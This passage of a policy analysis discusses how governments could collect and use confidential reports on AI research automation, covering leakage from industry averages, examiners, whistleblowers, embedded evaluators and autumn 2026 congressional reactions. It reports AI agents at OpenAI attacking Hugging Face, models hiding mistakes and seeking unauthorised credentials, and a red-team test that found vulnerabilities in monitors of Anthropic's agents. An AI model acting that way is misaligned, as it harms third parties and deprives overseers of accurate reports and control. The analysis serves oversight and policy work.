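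The exemption does not stop hackers or let an agency withhold records from Congress. ARI borrows its reporting system from the SEC. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing database and took companies' earnings announcements before publication. According to the SEC, traders made at least $4.1 million from them. Automation figures could become just as valuable once frontier developers sell shares to the public. ARI would require security controls that match the sensitivity of the filings, but it leaves the details open.

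Even the public summaries that ARI proposes for safety, evaluation and oversight could reveal dangerous information. Charnock and colleagues write that a company can usually describe safely how it trains a model to behave, but that details of the specific safeguards that catch misbehaviour could help someone evade them. For example, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A public summary could mention this test but would have to leave out how the attacks worked.

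### What an industry average gives away

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could combine companies' reports into industry-wide figures. ARI's yearly public report would do something similar. Combining reports works well when hundreds of companies contribute, but ARI's rules would cover only a handful.

Suppose three companies report that agents ran 20%, 26% and 44% of their research computing, and the government publishes the average, 30%. Each company knows its own figure, so it can work out the average of the others:

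average of the others = (number of companies × published average − own figure) / (number of companies − 1)

| Company | Own figure | Sum of the other two | Average of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 70 | 35% |
| B | 26% | 64 | 32% |
| C | 44% | 46 | 23% |

Company C can now estimate each rival's figure to within three points and knows that it is far ahead. Company A knows that it is behind, so even an average could encourage it to race. If B has voluntarily published its 26%, A can calculate C's exact figure, 70 − 26 = 44.

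A fourth company makes individual figures a little harder to work out. If company D reports 30%, the average is still 30%, and A can work out only that the other three average about 33%. If B publishes its figure, A knows that C's and D's figures add up to 74, but not what each one is. If D publishes too, A can again work out C's exact figure. When some companies publish voluntarily, the others' figures therefore become less confidential, which is one reason statistical agencies withhold totals that only a few firms contribute to.

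The government could round the average to the nearest ten points. In the three-company example, A would then know only that C's figure was between 29% and 59%, even after B had published its own. But rounding could also hide the changes that an early warning is meant to reveal. If C's share rose from 44% to 55%, the average would rise to only 33.7%, and the government would still publish 30%.

Delaying publication would probably protect companies better. A company learns little about a rival's current position from a year-old average, since AI's share of research can rise from almost nothing to a quarter within months. Officials would still see each company's figure when it arrived, but the public would get only a historical record, too late to serve as a warning.

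### The 2024 reporting rule

The US government has collected confidential information from frontier developers before. In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports under the Defense Production Act, and the department began collecting them in January 2024. In September 2024 it proposed a rule to make the reports regular.

Under the proposal, a company would have notified the department every quarter if it planned, within the next six months, to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or to acquire a very large computing cluster. It would then have had 30 days to answer questions about:

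- its training and development of these models, and how it protected that work from physical and digital attacks;
- who owned and held the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how the company protected them;
- the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and what the company had done to reduce the risks.

The rule did not single out research automation, though officials could have asked about it as part of a company's development work.

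Fist and colleagues note that the government never finalized the rule. The most likely reason is the change of president. The public comment period closed in October 2024, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. That removed the instruction behind the rule, although the Defense Production Act remained.

The Act already restricted officials from disclosing information that companies supplied in confidence, and it allowed the government to inspect their records, so confidentiality does not appear to have been the main obstacle. The duty was weak because it rested on an order that the next president could cancel alone. ARI wants Congress to write its proposed duty into law, which would make it harder to drop, though the whole plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

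### Examiners and whistleblowers

Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate its automation if it feared government intervention. Someone outside the company would therefore need access to its internal records.

ARI would start with government examiners because it sees no healthy market for private ones yet. Like the Federal Reserve teams that continuously supervise the largest banks, on which ARI models them, they would inspect how companies manage all five of ARI's risk areas, including automated research. But an automation filing would get its own examination only if it seemed to need one, and a company that consistently understated its figures might never arouse suspicion.

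Random checks would make misreporting harder, and examiners could do them without removing confidential information. Suppose a company reports that agents ran 30% of the computing for its experiments on their own. An examiner at the company's offices draws 400 jobs at random, with each job's chance of selection proportional to the computing it used, and finds that agents ran 160 of them, or 40%. If the company's figure were right, about 95% of such samples would fall between 25% and 35%. The examiner could report a problem without copying any job records.

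The examiner would have to judge whether a person had directed each job and would also need a complete list of chips, since a company could leave out those it rents from a cloud provider. Comparing the list with invoices and electricity use would help catch omissions.

Examiners would learn valuable secrets, and some would later want jobs at AI companies. ARI would rotate them and restrict their moves to and from the companies they examine. If private examiners eventually took over some of the work, companies would pay them through a fund that the regulator runs, and no examiner could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one company. These rules would protect secrecy and independence, but they could put off the specialists the government most needs to hire.

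Employees can reveal what an examiner misses, such as a second cluster or an instruction to approve jobs in bulk. California's SB 53 protects employees who report activities they reasonably believe pose a catastrophic danger or break the law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025, would strengthen protection for people who report security vulnerabilities, legal violations and dangers to public safety. ARI also wants statutory protection, and under its plan a whistleblower's report could lead to an examination.

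These protections may not cover an employee who knows only that a company exaggerated a figure it reported voluntarily, because the exaggeration may be neither illegal nor dangerous. A legal duty to file would make a knowingly false figure a violation, but staff can't notice that a filing is false if they never see it. Companies could show each filing to the research managers whose work it describes, though more people would then know its contents.

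### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have also begun to bring in outside evaluators, whose findings the public can sometimes read. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that these evaluators need to work inside the company because the problems behind OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, and tests of the finished model could not have caught them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. They could test a claim about automation in the same way.

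In September Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), published on October 13, cites two people familiar with the companies' talks with evaluators who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared revealing trade secrets. According to Reuters, both were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, but by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on. Reuters also saw a contract of the kind AI companies already use with evaluation firms. Such contracts can bar a firm from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent.

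Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text. It normally redacts confidential information, and evaluators can say whether it made major redactions.

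Even evaluators who keep control of their conclusions may hold back. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the evaluators had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said that worry about deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had affected their decisions about drafting and redacting the report. A government examiner who has a legal right of entry and doesn't need an invitation would have less reason to hold back.

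Anthropic appears to have come closer to keeping its pledge than OpenAI has. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published two days after the Reuters story, the company said it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It gave computing and training information as examples of what it can't share publicly. Evaluators are meant to examine the evidence on the public's behalf.

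OpenAI's four agreements, announced on November 16, are narrower. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If Apollo's assessors are contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access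 that Altman had promised.

Measures to protect trade secrets can also make it harder to compare companies. Reuters reports that the negotiators discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR had already assessed internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a single report, which Charnock and colleagues cite as the first such comparison. If the restriction covered whole organisations, METR could not do this as an embedded evaluator. A regulator could still compare companies if the law gave it the full reports, including the passages companies redact for the public.

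### Opening internal models to competitors

An opposing view is that companies race to automate research partly because they can keep the results to themselves. Under a proposal called internal model transparency, a company that used a model internally would also have to offer it to researchers at rival companies.

Suppose Anthropic has the best coding model and Google DeepMind has the best model for science. Anthropic could use its coding model to speed up its research and overtake DeepMind in science. If DeepMind's researchers could use the same coding model, they could combine it with their better scientific data and stay ahead. Each company would then gain less from automating its own research and would have more reason to invest in other things. Rivals' safety teams could also look for faults in models such as the internal one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

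The proposal could backfire in the short term, because it would let companies that had fallen behind catch up. Companies would also keep building strong coding models, since customers pay a lot for them. A regulator would have to stop companies from giving rivals weakened models or charging them an absurd price. If the rule applied only in the United States, Chinese companies could continue without it.

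This rule would also spread access to the models that are most dangerous to expose. A few officials might learn from a filing that a company had a model with unusual hacking skills, but the rule would let employees of every rival use that model. Rivals could learn what the model can do, but not how much research it does inside the company that built it, so a government would still need the reports to find that out.

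## What a government could decide on the basis of the reports

A government with reliable reports could respond in ways that range from asking a company to explain a figure it reported to ordering it to stop some of its research. An automation figure by itself can justify only the milder steps, because it shows how a company works but gives little evidence of whether anyone is in danger.

### Six possible decisions

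| Decision | What the figure would have to show | What else officials would need |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the company a question | A change that the filing doesn't explain | Nothing |
| Examine the company | A large rise, or two figures that conflict | Access to the records behind the filing |
| Require more frequent reports | A rise so fast that each figure is out of date when it arrives | Evidence that the company hasn't just changed how it counts |
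| Revise safety standards early | Rises at several companies | Tests showing which abilities have outgrown the standards |
| Give CAISI more staff | Automation rising faster than CAISI can assess the resulting models | A list of the work its present staff can't do |
| Limit some automated research | Agents doing a specific, risky kind of research with little human review | Evidence of severe danger and of inadequate safeguards |

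Officials can start asking questions and carrying out examinations on limited evidence, because these do little harm if the reported figure turns out to be wrong. But the office that receives a report may not be the one that can act on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposed that a Commerce Department bureau receive reports of dangerous AI abilities, sort them and pass them on to other agencies. Reports on automation would need to be passed on in a similar way, because a jump in automation may matter most to the people who defend computer networks or prepare for epidemics.

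Under ARI's plan, examiners' findings would also inform the next revision of the safety standards. If revisions came once a year and a company's automation jumped in the second month, the standards would stay the same for another ten months. A law could bring the revision forward when several companies passed a set threshold. Officials would still need to test the models, since a compute share doesn't show whether they have become better at hacking or biology.

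The decision to give CAISI more staff depends least on the reported figures. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give it at least $84 million a year, more than five times its present budget, and an earlier proposal from their institute would give it 184 staff. They favor spending the money now because the new staff could work on other AI risks even if research automation stalled. Waiting for the figures to justify the spending would also be a mistake, because Congress would still have to approve the money and CAISI would then have to find the specialists.

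Limits on research need much stronger evidence. ARI would let a few senior officials halt a dangerous activity immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would require substantial evidence of severe harm that was already happening or imminent. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reports that Anthropic, which has drafted its own bill, wants the Commerce Department to be able to ask a court to block a model with dangerous abilities and insufficient safeguards, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment.

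A filing that shows agents running 60% of a company's experiments would meet none of these tests. However, ARI's plan contains a second route to a halt. Every developer would have to set thresholds for automated research in its safety framework and state when it would stop. If a company reported crossing its own threshold and carried on, it would be breaking its framework, and the government could act without proving that a disaster was near. This would work only if ARI's minimum standards made those thresholds meaningful.

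### Conditional pacing

The July 2026 letter from AI company employees asked for the means to "pace" automated AI development but did not define the word precisely. Fist and colleagues turn the idea into an if-then rule. Someone would identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If companies crossed one, the government would give them incentives to move computing power and staff from that research to other uses, such as serving more customers, building new applications, or making AI models safer and society better able to withstand them.

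Suppose a company uses 100,000 chips for research, and its agents use 40,000 of them to design and test new training methods with little human review. If the threshold for such work were 25,000 chips, the company might move 15,000 to running medical software for hospitals, or to research on monitoring its agents. All the chips would still be in use, and agents would still do a lot of research.

Fist and colleagues think concrete thresholds could help people who disagree about AI's future to compromise. Someone who doubts that automation will ever speed up progress much can accept a high threshold because they expect no company to reach it. The rule also leaves room for growth. Fist and colleagues want to avoid daily jumps like that of Claude Mythos Preview, and progress could be much faster than it is now without coming close to that. They also fear that if governments prepare nothing, public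 anger after an accident will lead to cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

A bill already in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is much blunter. It would pause work on any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of ARI's threshold, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and safety rules in place. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, companies could not even fine-tune such systems during the pause. The pause would apply regardless of how much of a company's research its agents did.

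Fist and colleagues leave open which research the conditional rule should cover and whether the government should influence where the freed resources go. To enforce the rule, officials would need to know what the agents were working on, which a company-wide automation figure would not show and ARI's four broad categories might not. Companies could also relabel the work. Running research agents and answering customers are both inference, so a company that promised to move chips to inference could keep them working on its next model. Fist and colleagues want CAISI and industry to develop technology for verifying how companies use their chips, including a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. They also want the US government to use its talks with China to prepare common guidelines, because American companies could lose their lead if a limit applied only to them.

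Anthropic's chief executive called for pacing in September, but the company has not turned the idea into law either. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, wrote that the company was still working on "if or how" such ideas could become policy language.

### A trigger at a quarter of the research

If a law had set the threshold at AI leading a quarter of a company's research, Anthropic would have crossed it in August 2026, when Claude led 26%.

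There are good reasons to call this a false alarm. The share was one percentage point above the line, and it would have fallen just below if Anthropic had moved one in 25 of the AI-led tasks down a level. Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*, which draws on the Washington Post, reports that people checked Claude's ratings but doesn't say how many they corrected. At 26%, the simple formula gives a speedup of about 1.3 even if AI works ten times as fast as people, and in August Anthropic still judged itself below its own twofold threshold.

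A hasty version of the law could also have penalised companies for being open. Anthropic was the only company that published such a share, and OpenAI's figures measured other things. Unless the law required every developer to measure its research in the same way, it would have applied to the company that measured most thoroughly. Fist and colleagues warn against policies that put more cautious companies at a disadvantage.

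The case for an early warning is that Anthropic published the 26% figure on September 17, 49 days before METR reported that the company's pace had roughly doubled and 54 days before the company accepted that it had reached its threshold. An examiner who visited the company that week could have seen the internal test scores while most outsiders were still judging the company by its released models.

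The warning may still have come too late, because METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the twofold threshold by July 15. A line at 10% would have given an earlier warning. Claude's share was 1% in mid-February, and it would have passed 10% in late April if it rose by the same number of points each month, or in late June if it grew by the same proportion each month, both before July 15. But it is easy to choose the right line after the event, and at 10% the formula predicts almost no speedup, so a line that low would probably produce more false alarms at other companies.

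The figures support either reading, so the government should base its use of the trigger on the consequences of being wrong. If crossing 25% led to an examination, a false alarm would take up a few weeks of some examiners' time. If it stopped research, a company could have to halt its work because of how a few hundred tasks were classified. A single share is good enough to prompt an examination but nowhere near good enough to justify stopping research.

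A second indicator would make harsher measures easier to defend. The obvious one is how fast a company's internal models are improving, since that shows whether automation is speeding up AI progress, as people fear it will.

| | Internal models improve at the old pace | Internal models improve much faster |
|---|---|---|
| **AI leads less than a quarter** | No action | Look for another cause, such as a larger training run |
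| **AI leads more than a quarter** | Examine the company and check the oversight of its agents | Examine at once and consider limits |

Suppose each of the two indicators gives a false alarm in 10% of quiet quarters and catches 80% of real accelerations, and their errors are unrelated. Acting only when both cross their thresholds would cut false alarms to 1% of quiet quarters (0.1 × 0.1) but catch only 64% of accelerations (0.8 × 0.8). Acting when either crosses would catch 96% of accelerations but give false alarms in 19% of quiet quarters. A government could therefore open an examination on either signal and impose limits only on both. In practice, combining the indicators would help less than this, because both come from the same company's records and could be wrong for the same reason.

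A government would also need to place the second line carefully. In September, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. If the line had been at 1.5, Anthropic would have crossed both lines that month. If it had been at 2, Anthropic would have crossed it only in the autumn, according to METR's central estimate or Anthropic's own prospectus. Neither indicator shows whether people still control the work, so officials would also want to know what share of changes experts review.

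### What officials did in autumn 2026

Autumn 2026 was the first real test of how officials respond to automation figures. OpenAI published its report on September 6 and Anthropic on September 17, but by then lawmakers were already reacting to other events.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their superintelligence ban on September 3, before either report. A day later, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) described Congress as busy with other things, although OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. The mood changed on September 8, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (Reuters, 2026) linked lawmakers' calls for new rules to warnings from him and another Anthropic researcher.

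The next day Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency develop ways to track and control AI agents, and cited Hugging Face as the reason. According to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI about the attack that same day, and Hawley's subcommittee opened an investigation. On September 14, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing, which The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* says was to cover the testing of frontier models, China's access to chips, and cyberattacks. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill by September 15. None of these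 moves can have been a response to Anthropic's figures. Press accounts traced them to the attack and the resignation, with little sign that OpenAI's report played a part.

The moves that came later are harder to sort.

| Date (2026) | What officials did | Stated or reported reason | Connection with automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft stronger AI safety recommendations | The debate over slowing AI | The November recommendations would let California cap recursive self-improvement |
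| September 23–24 | Sanders and Casar introduced their ban | Fear of superintelligence | The pause depends on training compute |
| September 24 | Senator Ben Ray Luján asked for a Senate committee on AI | July's security incidents, British tests and experts' warnings | None given |
| November 19 | Senator John Hickenlooper asked for a Senate committee and a plan for regulation | The growing risk of a catastrophe | He wants Congress to consider banning recursive self-improvement |

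Newsom's order came in the same week as Anthropic's figures, and Scripps News presented the order as a response to the wider debate that Coxon's resignation had amplified. That week OpenAI also disclosed six incidents in which its models had behaved in unexpected or concerning ways, such as hiding mistakes and seeking credentials they weren't authorised to have, and this disclosure competed with Anthropic's figures for attention.

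Officials showed more interest in automation in November. Hickenlooper (2026) wrote that a ban might prevent AI systems from "autonomously advancing beyond our ability to control them", and Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would add audits for self-improvement. Both moves became public after METR's report and Anthropic's announcement that it had reached its threshold, so those events are more likely to have influenced them than September's 26% figure. But Coxon and Amodei had already warned about self-improving AI in September, and no official in these accounts cited an automation figure as the reason for acting.

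The administration responded to incidents as well, through Clayton's task force. Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "hoax". Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive at two hearings in early December about the risk of advanced chips reaching China. However, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) cites the growing share of work that AI does autonomously, along with the cyberattacks, among the reasons advocates want regulation.

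An incident is easier to act on than a percentage. The attack on Hugging Face had a victim, a company to question and a subcommittee that could claim the subject, while nobody in Congress was responsible for reading automation figures. But the autumn was a weak test of whether such figures can prompt action, because the House had only four working days after September 14 before members left to campaign, and the figures were new, reported voluntarily and hard to compare. A regulator whose job was to read them might have reacted differently.

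### A joint committee on automated research

The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes that Congress assign the issue of automated AI research to a joint select committee, a special panel of House and Senate members. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, considers the potential threat from automated AI research "significant and time-sensitive enough for Congress to act decisively".

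Most similar proposals cover AI in general. Luján's proposed Senate select committee would hold hearings, recommend policies and coordinate the work of existing committees (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Luján argued that AI cuts across too many committees for any one of them to follow it, and cautioned Congress against assuming that every prediction about AI is right. Senator Chris Van Hollen supports a joint committee. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, prefers a bipartisan commission with members from inside and outside government, like the one that followed the September 11 attacks.

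A committee on automated research could do some of what the reports are meant to make possible. It could ask companies about a sudden rise in their figures, call their researchers to testify, compare figures across companies and press for funding for CAISI. If Congress gave it the power to subpoena records, it could start before any reporting law passed. It could not examine a company every quarter or order a halt, so a regulator would still have to do both. Senate Democrats already formed a working group on AI three years ago, but Senator Hickenlooper admits to "a perception that we haven't done anything", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

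The main obstacle to a joint committee is that existing committees would lose influence. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his and other committees "makes no sense", though he hopes for a bipartisan agreement on catastrophic risks. Sanders and Ron Wyden, who both expect to chair committees next year, have not endorsed one. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a select panel. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule out such a panel. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer over Van Hollen on December 1, and Schumer had not given his view of a joint committee.
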